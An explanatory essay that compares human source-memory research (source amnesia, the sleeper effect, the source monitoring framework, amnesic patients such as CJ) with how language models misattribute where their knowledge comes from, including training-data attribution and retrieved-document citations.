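# Human source-memory errors and cryptomnesia as models for how language models misattribute their knowledge

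## Knowing a fact and knowing where it came from

Source memory is memory for where, when, how or from whom a person learned something. Psychologists distinguish it from item memory, which is memory for the content itself, such as a fact, a word or an idea. People can remember a fact after forgetting how they learned it (source amnesia), and they sometimes reproduce another person's idea believing it is new or their own (cryptomnesia). Language models make similar errors. A model can answer a question correctly but name the wrong source for the answer, or be unable to name one.

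Suppose a man asks his neighbour about simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. She correctly tells him that grapefruit juice raises the level of the drug in the blood, but when he asks how she knows, she cannot say whether she learned it from her doctor, a newspaper or an advertisement. He then asks a language model, which gives the same fact and cites a paper in a medical journal. Unlike the neighbour, the model has given a source, but the paper may not exist or may be about something else. Even if the paper is real and reports the effect, the model may have learned the fact elsewhere.

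### Content and origin in human memory

The HED Task Catalog's *Source Memory Task* describes the usual laboratory test. Participants study items under two or more conditions. For example, they might hear some words in a man's voice and others in a woman's. Later they decide whether they studied each word and, if they recognise it, say which voice spoke it. The first decision measures item memory and the second measures source memory. Outside the laboratory, the source may also be the person's own mind. Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone trying to decide whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

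A second pair of terms comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who in 1972 distinguished episodic from semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own life, with their time and place. Semantic memory is general knowledge, which Tulving first tied closely to language and later widened to knowledge of the world. *Context Size and Set Size Effects* classes knowing that "dog" is "Hund" in German as semantic memory, and remembering the moment of learning it as episodic. Renoult and Rugg explain in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* that Tulving held in 1972 that semantic memory contains no record of how a person acquired its contents. On that view, the neighbour's knowledge of grapefruit juice is intact, but she has no episodic memory of learning it.

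The two pairs of terms do not correspond exactly, which matters for any comparison with machines. A participant who recognises the word "table" in an experiment has known the word since childhood, but she is reporting that it appeared on the list. That is a fact about an event, so Tulving counted list learning as episodic. Laboratory item memory is therefore often memory for an episode with most of the detail missing. The neighbour's fact about simvastatin is also item memory in the broad sense, but it is general knowledge. A language model's knowledge of simvastatin looks more like the neighbour's knowledge than like the participant's memory of the list.

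The line between episodic and semantic memory is also not sharp. Someone who learned "Hund" this morning may produce it from general knowledge, from the memory of this morning, or from both. In his original chapter, Tulving drew the line "primarily for the convenience of communication". He later argued that the two systems work on partly different principles, but he maintained throughout that they interact. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) lists another proposal, that all memories start out episodic and some become semantic as they lose their context. If that is right, losing the source is a normal stage in coming to know something.

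### What a dissociation shows

Much of the evidence that content and source are separate comes from dissociations. A dissociation is a finding that one ability changes while another does not, which suggests that the two depend on different information or processes. *Control the source*, a study of patients with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus, summarizes earlier findings that frontal damage impairs source memory with little or no loss of item memory, whereas damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, affects both.

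A patient who recognizes items but cannot recall their sources does not prove that the brain stores the two in different places. Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation* that the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out in 1955 that one task may simply be more vulnerable to damage than the other. Source questions are plausibly more vulnerable, since the test shows the participant the item but leaves her to recover the source. Teuber wanted a double dissociation, in which one patient fails the first task and passes the second, and another patient, with damage elsewhere, does the reverse. A difference in difficulty cannot easily explain both results.

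Episodic and semantic memory do show a double dissociation. Early Alzheimer's disease typically damages episodic memory and leaves semantic memory intact until later, while semantic dementia, a disorder that begins in the anterior temporal lobe, damages semantic memory first. But this does not prove that there are two systems. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. It would be wrong to infer two digestive systems from these cases, because one system digests both foods, with small chemical differences along the way. Davies accepts that the inference from a double dissociation to two systems is not a proof, but defends it as an inference to the best available explanation, which other evidence can strengthen or weaken.

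Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*, scanned 40 people while they recalled the brand name that went with a logo. In one task the pairings were real, and in the other they were mismatched pairings that participants had learned earlier in the experiment. The researchers predicted that successful recall would engage different brain networks in the two tasks. Instead, in the networks they had chosen beforehand, the data were about 13 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. A second analysis, of regions selected from the data, also favored no difference but was inconclusive. These results seem to conflict with the evidence from patients, but Chater's allergy example suggests how both could be true. If the two kinds of recall use nearly all the same parts of the brain, and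 each also needs one small part of its own, scans of healthy people will look alike for both, but damage to one of those small parts will still impair one kind of recall and spare the other.

Whether age appears to impair source memory but not item memory can also depend on how responses are scored. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, showed 18 younger and 18 older adults pictures of objects on background scenes, then repeated each picture with the object on the same side or the other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the older group scored lower on both item memory (0.74 against 0.83) and source memory (0.32 against 0.49). When the researchers analysed the same responses with a statistical model that estimates guessing separately, the source deficit remained but the item deficit was no longer statistically significant.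 With groups this small, that is weak evidence that item memory was spared.

Whether an ability counts as "spared" also depends on how much of it remains. H.M., the best-known patient with amnesia, could not learn the meaning of any of eight rare words in an experiment that Duff and colleagues describe. Healthy participants needed about seven trials, and the experimenters estimated that H.M. would have needed 335. Later work found that he had picked up a little about people who became famous after his surgery. Duff and colleagues complain that researchers stopped asking whether amnesia harms semantic learning as badly as episodic learning and moved to the easier question of whether any semantic learning is possible, then treated evidence of some learning as an answer to the original question.

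All of this also applies to language models. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly but names a correct source for only five. That is a dissociation between knowing facts and knowing their sources, but it does not show that training left no trace of the other sources. A paper's exact title is a longer and rarer string of words than an answer like "grapefruit juice", so it would be harder to produce in any case. The five correct sources also would not show that the model keeps track of its sources in general.

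### What a language model has to draw on

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. At each point in a text, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on documents by adjusting the weights slightly at each step so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 365 million web passages, going through the collection twice. The trained model could complete about a third of a large set of factual sentences, such as one that names a college and leaves out its country, without being given any document.

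A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the classic test, which gives a model an incomplete sentence like "Dante was born in" and measures how highly it ranks the correct missing word.

A model can also draw on the text in its context window, which is everything it receives as input when it answers: the question, the earlier part of the conversation, and any document that the user pastes in or a search tool fetches. This text changes the answer without changing the weights. This is like the neighbour reading the fact about grapefruit juice off a leaflet in her hand instead of recalling it. She would seldom confuse the two while still holding the leaflet.

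### Three questions in one

When the man asks where the model got its fact about simvastatin, he could be asking which training documents caused the answer, which documents support it, or whether it came from the conversation or the weights. These questions can have different answers, and people often don't say which one they mean.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions that separate the first two. Let $D$ be the set of training documents and $M_D$ the model trained on them. A document $s$ is a causal source of an answer ("contributive" in the paper's terms) if the model trained without it, $M_{D \setminus s}$, would answer differently. An answer can be counted as different only if its meaning changes. Suppose a model says that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across. By that standard, $s$ contributed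 if the model trained without it would say "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would say "3,475,000 metres".

A document is a supporting source ("corroborative", in their terms) if it states or entails the answer. This doesn't depend on which model gave the answer or whether the document was in that model's training data.

The causal source of a well-known fact is often a set of documents. If ten thousand web pages warn against taking simvastatin with grapefruit juice, deleting any one of them from the training data wouldn't change the model's answer, though deleting all of them might change it.

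An invented example shows that the source that supports a model's answer may not be the one that caused it. Suppose the training documents include 200 pages about various statins, the family of drugs that includes simvastatin, and each page warns that grapefruit juice raises the level of the drug it covers. Another page mentions that a new drug, lorustatin, is a statin. There is also a single trial report, which found that grapefruit juice raises the level of lorustatin. The model outputs this fact about lorustatin and names the trial report as its source. It gives the same answer after its developers retrain it without the report, but not after they restore the report and remove the 200 pages. The 200 pages therefore caused the answer, though none of them mentions lorustatin, and the report supports the answer but did not cause it.

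A fact-checker would rightly accept the citation, and the cited report is the source a patient needs. But predicting when the model will go wrong requires knowing about the 200 pages that led it to this answer, because they would lead it to give the same answer about the statins that grapefruit juice does not affect.

Something like this happens in real models. Retraining a large model for every document takes too much computation, so Chang and colleagues gave the trained model one extra training step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Sentences that a dataset marked as stating the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, and passages from an ordinary word-matching search raised it by 0.41%. Passages chosen by their estimated effect on the model raised it by 0.90%, although far fewer of them stated the fact. For the model's correct answer that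 the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top-ranked passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was the biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California.

The substitute is imperfect because it measures what a passage adds at the end of training. If the model has already absorbed a passage's content, the passage may add little the second time, even if it taught the model a lot the first time. The mismatch also shrank as models grew and trained for longer, because influential passages more often stated the fact, but it was still present in the largest model the researchers trained.

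The same split can appear among documents in the context window. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports a case in which a model with ten retrieved documents correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were both American, and cited the appropriate pages. When the researchers removed the documents one at a time, removing one of the cited documents hardly affected the output, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed it. This is a single example, and the measure counts changes in the citations as well as in the answer, so it shows only that the documents a model cites can differ from those that influence its output, not how often they do.

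A model's answer may not reveal whether it came from the conversation or from the weights. Suppose the man pastes in a leaflet about simvastatin before asking his question. The leaflet states the fact, and very likely so did many training documents. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes the general point that when both routes lead to identical text, the text cannot show which one produced it. If an experimenter alters the leaflet so that it contradicts the training data, the answer shows which source the model followed. But it shows this only for the altered leaflet, and what a model does in a conflict may depend on other things in the prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept the content of a claim fixed and varied only its stated authority, and this changed which source the models followed.

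One could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) calls the reply a source report, which it defines as a claim about how the model produced the answer. A source report can be false even when the document it names is real and agrees with every word of the answer.

### Likeness and prediction

The neighbour and the model can both supply the fact, but neither is reliable about where it came from. Does people's tendency to remember a fact but not its source predict similar errors in models, or do the two only look alike?

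Similar memory errors in people and language models are only weak evidence of a similar cause. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the kinds of list-learning tests that psychologists give people. The models made some familiar mistakes, such as recognising a word that was never on the list because it was related to words that were. Yet they recalled the lists almost perfectly, which no one would expect of a person making those mistakes. The paper also repeats an old warning from psychology that theories with incompatible assumptions can produce the same memory effects. *Before the Word* (2026), which uses research on the tip-of-the-tongue state to study how models fail to name things, limits its analogy to "a pattern of outcomes and nothing else".

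Predicting a model's errors from research on people takes more than knowing that both misattribute what they know. Johnson and Mitchell note, for example, that people confuse sources more often when the sources resemble each other. Before running any experiment, one could predict from this that a model will mix up two similar papers on simvastatin more often than a paper and an advertisement. If it did, we would have learned something about the model from research on people that we could not learn from its wrong citation alone, though the cause of the confusion might still differ between people and the model.

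## Source amnesia: keeping a fact and losing the occasion of learning it

In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but forgets the occasion of learning it, as the neighbour may have done with grapefruit juice. If she had lost the fact too, that would be ordinary forgetting. People can also be wrong about how they know a fact without having source amnesia. If the neighbour had remembered a doctor at her clinic telling her, but named the wrong doctor, she would have kept the occasion and misattributed the source.

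Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, measured this distinction. Their participants learned facts from one of two experimenters. The researchers called it source forgetting when participants recalled a fact but credited the wrong experimenter, and source amnesia when they recalled the fact but said they had guessed it or read it in a newspaper. By this definition, a person with source amnesia may still name a source, such as a newspaper, in place of the occasion they have forgotten.

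The neighbour may also never have stored the source. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* cites evidence that poor attention during learning harms source memory more than item memory. Someone half listening to the radio might take in a fact but nothing about the programme. To an observer, this looks just like forgetting the source, because in both cases she knows the fact but cannot say where it came from.

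Research on hypnosis, which gave source amnesia its name, offers one way to distinguish a lost source from one that a person never stored. Evans and Thorn reported the effect in *Two types of posthypnotic amnesia* (1966). In the experiment, as described in *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging* (Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues, 1991), an experimenter read three obscure facts to hypnotised people. Some later recalled one or more of the facts but not that the experimenter had read them. A suggestion brings on this kind of amnesia, and another suggestion can cancel it. John Kihlstrom, in a paper on recognition in posthypnotic amnesia, concludes that the memories are still stored but the person temporarily cannot reach them. His conclusion concerns posthypnotic amnesia in general, so it does not prove that everyone in the 1966 experiment could have recovered the source.

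### Two experimenters and invented facts

Clinicians described source amnesia long before it had a name. In 1911 Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder associated with alcoholism. A few minutes later she could give some of the details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had passed through her mind by chance. In 1981 Schacter, Tulving and Wang told a young man with a head injury some little-known facts, for example that Theodore Roosevelt held the world record for shaking hands. Twenty minutes later he knew more than half the answers, but he remembered the source of only 11% of those. He usually said he had guessed, or had read the fact in a newspaper or magazine.

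These cases might be extreme versions of an ordinary memory failure. In a 1977 experiment by Brown, Deffenbacher and Sturgill, students recognised 96% of the faces they had seen two days earlier, but picked the correct room out of two for only 58%, where guessing would give 50%. However, the students had to choose a room, so they could not say that they didn't remember seeing the face in either. The patients could say they didn't remember, but each had only one experimenter, so they could not name the wrong one.

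Schacter and colleagues made both errors possible. They invented facts that nobody could have learned outside the laboratory, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. Some were about famous people and others about made-up people such as "Alice Reznak". They also mixed in questions with well-known answers, such as what Al Capone did, so that "school" or "newspapers" would sometimes be the right answer when they asked where a participant had learned something.

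The eight patients in the first experiment had severe memory disorders with various causes, including early Alzheimer's disease, encephalitis and head injury. Most could recall no more than a word or two from a list of 20, so an ordinary study list would not have worked. Two experimenters, a man and a woman, sat at opposite ends of a table and asked questions. When the patient could not answer, the experimenter who had asked supplied the answer. They repeated the question after one or four others, each of which took about half a minute. If a patient happened to guess an answer the experimenters had invented, the experimenter said it was wrong and gave a different one, so that a lucky guess could not later be mistaken for memory.

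Four people without amnesia, of similar age and intelligence, scored above 90% on both facts and sources. To compare the groups at the same level of item memory, the researchers needed healthy people who remembered as little as the patients did. They read 54 invented facts to 24 University of Toronto students and tested half after 20 minutes and half after a week. The students tested after a week recalled almost exactly the same share of the facts as the patients. The last three columns of the table divide up the facts each group recalled.

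| Group and delay | Facts recalled | Credited the right experimenter | Credited the wrong experimenter | Credited neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, up to a few minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, one week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

After a week, the students were much worse at telling the two experimenters apart, but they still nearly always knew that the fact came from the experiment. All eight patients recalled at least one fact without crediting either experimenter, compared with only five of the 12 students tested after a week. When they did credit an experimenter, the patients were right 61% of the time and the students 64%. The researchers concluded that weak memory in general might explain why people confuse two experimenters, but not why the patients so often forgot learning the facts in the experiment at all.

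The groups were matched on one score, but their tasks differed. The students were tested a week after hearing a long list, whereas the patients were tested minutes after hearing each answer, in the same session and with the people who had told them still at the table. This should have made it easier for the patients to remember the occasion, so the difference in procedure probably doesn't explain their source amnesia. The similarity between 61% and 64% is less certain, because the patients' 61% was not reliably above chance and they tended to credit whichever experimenter was asking the question at the time.

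The share of recalled facts that patients credited to neither experimenter varied widely, from 6% to 100% across the eight. It was higher in patients who did badly on tests sensitive to frontal lobe damage, with a correlation of 0.74, though the researchers looked for this only after seeing the results. They then tested four other patients who had similar scores on one of those tests but no severe memory disorder. These four recalled only 17% of the facts after half an hour, but always credited those they recalled to one of the experimenters. Poor frontal function without severe memory loss was evidently not enough to produce source amnesia on this test.

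Healthy people might forget how they learned a fact as often as the patients did if they waited months or years. Schacter and colleagues give the example of trying to remember who first told you that George Washington was the first president. They argue that healthy people would have to forget far more of the facts before they forgot how they learned them as often as the patients did. That may be true of invented facts heard once, but it can't be true of facts that people meet repeatedly, since almost everyone who grew up in the United States knows who Washington was and almost nobody remembers finding out. A language model's most reliable facts are also ones that its training documents repeat many times.

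### Older people at matched levels of recall

In their 1991 study, Schacter and colleagues used 40 of the invented facts to find out whether ageing harms source memory more than item memory. Forty older adults (average age 69) and 40 younger adults (average age 19) twice watched a video of a man and a woman reading out the facts. The researchers tested them on half of the facts after two minutes and on the other half after two hours. In one version of the video, the readers alternated in a random order, and in another, each read a whole block of facts before the other took over.

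With blocks, the older group recalled 80% of the facts and the younger group 75%, not a reliable difference. But for the facts they recalled, the older people named the right reader only 64% of the time, against 78% for the younger. With the random order, the older people recalled fewer facts, so the researchers showed the video four times to another 20 older people. These people recalled 81% of the facts, slightly above the younger group's 78%, and named the right reader about as often as the younger group did.

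Schacter and colleagues argued from the random-order result that difficulty alone did not explain the source deficit with blocks. If older people did badly on source questions only because those questions are harder, they should have done badly with the random order too. But the two extra showings also gave that group twice as many chances to learn who had said what, which could have hidden a deficit.

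Neither arrangement produced much source amnesia. The older people credited one of the two readers for more than 97% of the facts they recalled. They remembered the video but mixed up the readers. An earlier study by McIntyre and Craik had found appreciable source amnesia in older adults, but only after a week. By 1991 Schacter and his new colleagues also put less weight on the distinction between source amnesia and source forgetting. They wrote that researchers could separate the two by their scoring rules, but that there was no strong reason to think they differ in kind.

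### A boy who remembered for five years

The patients in 1984 had to remember a fact for only a few minutes. In *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025) followed CJ, an amnesic boy who remembered facts for years. Doctors diagnosed CJ with several brain tumours when he was 11. Scans after treatment showed shrinkage of the hippocampus on both sides and more general loss of brain tissue. His language and general knowledge were well preserved, but he couldn't reliably say what lessons he'd had at school.

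At 15, CJ began learning 12 three-letter abbreviations that he did not know, such as NCP for National Car Parks, and his 11-year-old sister learned them too. In three weekly sessions, Pauly‐Takacs showed each child the abbreviations on cards, read out the meanings, and then tested and corrected the child. CJ needed far more repetition than his sister, but he knew all 12 by the end of the third session. Nine weeks after training, he still knew all of them. He knew ten after a year and nine after five years, when his sister knew three.

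Pauly‐Takacs also asked CJ where he had learned each abbreviation and how long he had known it. He occasionally said she had taught him, but usually he named another source. He said he had known NCP for nine years from going to the car park, and IMF for three years from watching the quiz show *The Weakest Link*. One of the abbreviations was FOK, for "feeling of knowing", a term from research on how people judge their own memory. He said he had known it for six years from reading books. His answers for the same abbreviation changed between sessions, and they sounded just like his answers for abbreviations he had known beforehand.

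At two of the follow-ups, Pauly-Takacs asked CJ whether he had learned each abbreviation from her or elsewhere. He was right half the time, no better than chance. After five years, none of the sources he gave was correct. For half of the abbreviations he named Moulin, who had never attended the sessions. The researchers suggest that over the years CJ had come to see being taught by a researcher as a plausible explanation for what he knew. If so, some of his earlier correct answers may also have been inferences.

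One boy's results are limited evidence, especially when the only comparison is a sister four years younger. The abbreviations were also real, so CJ could have come across VAT or SMS again during the five years, which could have refreshed his memory and made his attribution to an outside source partly true. Further exposure is a less likely explanation for FOK, or for the wrong sources he gave during the weeks of training.

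The language model in the simvastatin example is more like CJ than like the neighbour. The neighbour says she doesn't know where she learned the fact, whereas CJ names a specific, plausible source. But people can forget a source without inventing another. When the 1984 patients credited neither experimenter, they made up an outside source only 30% of the time. One, for example, said she had read in a newspaper that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats. The rest of the time, they said they had guessed or worked out the answer. A theory of why CJ forgets the training must therefore also explain why he names car parks and quiz shows instead of saying he doesn't know.

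### Facts from fiction and arguments from bad sources

People with healthy memories also misjudge where their knowledge came from. In *Learning facts from fiction* (2003), Marsh, Meade and Roediger gave people short stories whose characters made true and false claims about the world, then tested the readers' general knowledge. Readers were more likely to give an answer if it had appeared in a story, whether it was right or wrong. They could often tell that the answer came from a story, but they often also believed they had known it before the experiment, even when it was false.

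Suppose a character in a story calls Sydney the capital of Australia. A reader later gives Sydney as the answer on a test, remembers that the story mentioned it, and says she knew it before reading the story. This error is narrower than source amnesia because she remembers the story but is mistaken about when her belief began. She therefore thinks the story confirmed something she already believed, when in fact it misled her.

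The sleeper effect is a related finding about opinions. In an experiment that Hovland and Weiss published in 1951, students read articles attributed either to a source they trusted or to one they did not. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was credited to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trusted sources changed more opinions, but four weeks later that advantage had gone. The usual explanation is that people stop associating the message with its source, so the arguments keep influencing them after the reason for doubting those arguments no longer comes to mind.

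Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that reminding listeners who the speaker was restored the difference in how persuasive trusted and distrusted speakers were. This shows that listeners would still have discounted a distrusted speaker's message if they had thought of the speaker. It does not prove that they had remembered the speaker all along, because the reminder gave them that information again.

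The gap between trusted and distrusted sources can also close just because the trusted source loses its advantage. A sleeper effect in the strict sense requires people who heard a discredited message to become more persuaded over time. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis, found such an increase when both the arguments and the discrediting information made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned that the source was unreliable only after receiving the message. The order plausibly matters because someone who distrusts a source from the start can dismiss its arguments while reading them, leaving little to influence them later. The effect is therefore real but conditional, and we shouldn't expect most messages from bad sources to gain influence just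 because time passes.

### Is source memory a layer on top of item memory?

In all of these cases, the content survives and the source is lost or goes unused. This suggests a simple view in which source memory depends on item memory. A person first remembers the item and then, if enough detail is available, where it came from. On this view, nobody could remember an item's source without remembering the item. If models worked the same way, a model that couldn't answer a question also couldn't identify the training document that contained the answer.

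When CJ's sister could not recall what an abbreviation meant, she still said, "I know we did these." She was looking at the card at the time, so she had recognised the abbreviation and forgotten only its meaning. Her case is therefore not a counterexample. A counterexample would be someone who could name the source of an item without recognising the item.

The usual laboratory test can't detect source memory for items that participants fail to recognize, because it asks about the source only after a participant has called an item old. In *Source memory for unrecognized items*, Starns, Hicks and colleagues (2008) also asked about the studied words that participants had wrongly called new. Participants named the right source for these words more often than chance when told that 25% of the test words were old, but not when told that 75% were.

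One explanation is that a test word produces two signals, one for how familiar it is and one for which source it came from. People who expect few old words demand a lot of familiarity before they say "old". They therefore reject some words they remember fairly well, and the source signal for those words can still be informative.

Brainerd, Gomes and Moran call the effect recollection without remembering, and their paper *The Two Recollections* gives other examples. In one study, children chose the right location for 39% of the pictures they had failed to recognise, where guessing would give 25%. In experiments with two-way source questions, people were right about 62% of the time for unrecognised items, against 50% by chance. Brainerd and colleagues explain this by distinguishing recollection of the item's presentation from recollection of the details that surrounded it, either of which can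 happen without the other.

Malejka and Bröder (2015), in *No source memory for unrecognized items when implicit feedback is avoided*, found a flaw in Starns and colleagues' procedure. If a participant called a word new, the source question followed only when the word was old. The question therefore revealed the mistake, and participants could try again to remember the word. Malejka and Bröder repeated the experiment with 80 people, who had judged words either for pleasantness or for how easy they were to picture. Half took the original test, and the other half answered a source question after every word, old or new.

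The original test strongly reproduced the effect among people who expected few old words. The data were 110 times more probable if participants had some memory for the source than if they were guessing. When the source question followed every word, the data were 12 times more probable if they were guessing. But each comparison included only 20 people. Malejka and Bröder also acknowledge that someone who has just called a word new may not try very hard to remember where it came from.

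A larger experiment suggests that a small effect remains without the feedback. In the University of Melbourne's *Does source memory exist for unrecognized items?*, 281 people studied words shown in one of two corners of a screen, then had to choose a corner for every word on the test. They chose the correct corner slightly more often than chance even for studied words they had called new.

Experiments on recall found a larger effect but are harder to interpret. Brainerd and colleagues describe a series in which people studied pairs of words and then tried to recall the second word when shown the first. They named the source correctly for 66% of the words they couldn't recall and 71% of the words they could, with chance at 50%. Malejka and Bröder object that participants might have answered the source question by remembering something about the first word. Ball et al. (2014) avoided this problem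 by using cues that nobody had studied, such as "vegetable" for the studied word "onion". In the experiments that used category cues, people could still name the source of a word they had failed to recall, but only if they had processed the words deeply when studying them. However, someone who can't recall "onion" might still recognise it, so these experiments are weaker evidence than the recognition tests would be if their results were undisputed.

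Chen, Gomes and Brainerd (2018), in *Explaining Recollection without Remembering*, tried to push item memory and source memory in opposite directions. Each item they presented had three source details: the gender of the voice, the item's category and the list it was on. When the three details were consistent, people remembered sources better and items worse than when one detail did not fit. A layered memory could produce that result if the remaining item memories came with better source information. Such a memory is harder to reconcile with their finding that source memory for unrecognised items was more robust when item memory was worse.

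Even if people can remember an item without its source, they may still retrieve the item first when they remember both. In earlier experiments that limited how long people had to answer, information about the item became available first. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) tested whether the two retrievals overlap. Some participants knew that a source question would immediately follow each word they called old. Others made all of their item decisions first, without knowing that there would be a source test. If the first group had started retrieving the source while still deciding whether the word was old, they should have gathered evidence about the item more slowly, and evidence about the source more quickly, than the second group. Neither speed, as estimated from response times and accuracy, differed reliably between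 the groups. The planned sample of about 60 participants was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, but a small overlap between the two retrievals could have gone unnoticed.

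## How people work out where a memory came from

CJ could have said he didn't know how he had learned NCP, but he named a car park. In their 1993 paper *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay proposed the source monitoring framework, a theory that covers errors like his. Their central claim is that memories carry no label naming their source. People work out the source when they remember, using whatever details come to mind. The same process produces both right and wrong answers. The theory can explain CJ's answer without assuming he had a special tendency to make things up. He knew what NCP stood for, nothing about the training sessions came to mind, and a car park was a reasonable place for a boy to have come across the name.

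*The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing* (Wulff, 2020) quotes the 1993 definition of source monitoring, which covers "making attributions about the origins of memories, knowledge, and beliefs". Knowledge and beliefs belong in the definition because a thought can come to mind without any trace of an event. In their encyclopedia article, Johnson and Mitchell explain that people expect a memory of an event to include details such as who was there and where it happened. If a thought lacks those details, people may attribute it to inference, general knowledge or belief. This may be why some of the amnesic patients in the 1984 experiment said they had guessed facts that an experimenter had told them minutes before.

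From 1934, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied a weak electric current to the brains of awake patients, and some of them reported what seemed to be scenes from their past. He concluded that the brain keeps a permanent record of everything a person has been conscious of. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) compares a slightly caricatured version of this theory to a library of video films, each tagged with the time and place of its recording.

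Sjöberg thinks the current more likely produced a sensation, such as a noise of voices, which the patient then took for a memory. Penfield's first such patient, a 14-year-old girl, heard people shouting at her and said they were her mother and brothers only after he asked. A later review of published cases found that whenever patients reported remembering speech or music, the surgeon had stimulated tissue bordering the part of the brain that processes sound. In an experiment by Fried and colleagues, stimulating the same region while patients tried to remember made them more likely to claim they had seen faces or lines that nobody had shown them. Sjöberg acknowledges that nobody can check Penfield's cases against the patients' lives, so some of the scenes may have been real memories. But he reports that in controlled memory tests, stimulation during recall has produced more false claims rather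 than better memory.

### From details to a source

People infer where a memory came from, starting with the details that come to mind. *Monitoring what is real* lists several kinds: where and when something happened, what it looked or sounded like, what it meant, how it felt, and what the person was thinking. The last kind includes traces of mental effort, such as reasoning or forming an image, which psychologists call cognitive operations. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio.

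Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and places than memories of imagined ones, which usually contain more cognitive operations. These differences are averages, so no single detail can establish where a memory came from. Johnson and Mitchell point out, for example, that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

People usually judge the source quickly and without deliberation, a process known in the framework as heuristic. Sometimes they then check more slowly and systematically, trying to remember more and reasoning about whether the first answer could be right. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a woman might vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then realise that Frank was out of town that day. Sjöberg's simpler example is that a mental picture of meeting your grandfather can't be a memory if he died before you were born.

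People also use plausibility to judge where a memory came from. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides she read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This works well as long as sources are predictable, but it misleads her when the paper prints something out of character. People who remember nothing about the source can still rely on plausibility, but then they are guessing.

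In this framework, the criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before deciding where a memory came from, and it changes with the person's goals. A witness who faintly pictures a man holding a knife may mention the knife when telling friends the story. In court, where a mistake could send someone to prison, she should ask herself whether she saw the knife or heard about it afterwards. People settle for less evidence when they are rushed or distracted, and according to Johnson and Mitchell, they make more source errors under these conditions.

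Johnson and Mitchell hold that the hippocampus binds the details of an event together, while frontal regions help to evaluate them later. This division might explain why, in the 1984 results, poor frontal function went with source amnesia in the amnesic patients but not in the four people without a severe memory disorder. Perhaps those four still remembered enough details to tell that the fact came from the experiment, even with a poor ability to evaluate them. This explanation fits the results, though nobody predicted it in advance.

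### The pharmacist and the doctor

Suppose a pharmacist warned the neighbour about grapefruit juice while handing over her first packet of simvastatin. A week later, the man next door asks how she knows. She remembers the counter, the pharmacist's voice and her embarrassment that people in the queue were listening. These details fit a pharmacy much better than a surgery or a newspaper, so she quickly settles on the pharmacist. She then checks this answer against what else she knows. She did collect the tablets herself that day, so she keeps the answer, which is correct.

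Now suppose he asks a year later, while she is cooking. She remembers only a woman in a white coat saying something about grapefruit. Her doctor is also a woman, and doctors give advice about drugs, so she says her doctor told her. If she had thought for a moment, she would have remembered that she has only spoken to this doctor by telephone and doesn't know what the doctor wears. But she is busy, the question is casual, and the answer sounds right.

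The systematic check failed. Forgetting the counter and the queue made the mistake possible, but she still knew enough to reject the doctor as the source, and she probably would have done so if she had been giving evidence at an inquiry into a poisoning. If the doctor had worn a white coat and seen her in person, the check would have found nothing wrong, and the missing details would have caused the error instead.

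### Heard, said or only thought

In both versions, the neighbour is choosing between two people, so both possible sources are outside her. She might also need to choose between two sources in her own mind or actions, for example when deciding whether she told her husband about the juice or only thought of telling him. Third, she might need to decide whether someone told her about the juice or she worked it out herself after reading that some foods interfere with drugs. Johnson and Carol Raye called this third kind of judgement reality monitoring when they introduced the idea in 1981, and it became part of the wider framework in the early 1990s.

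In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) set up two of these problems in a single conversation. Pairs of students took turns producing words while other students listened, and everyone later had to identify who had produced each word. Listeners had to tell two other people apart, while speakers had to tell their own words from their partner's. If cognitive operations help people identify a source, speakers had a clue that listeners lacked, because they might remember the effort of thinking of their own words.

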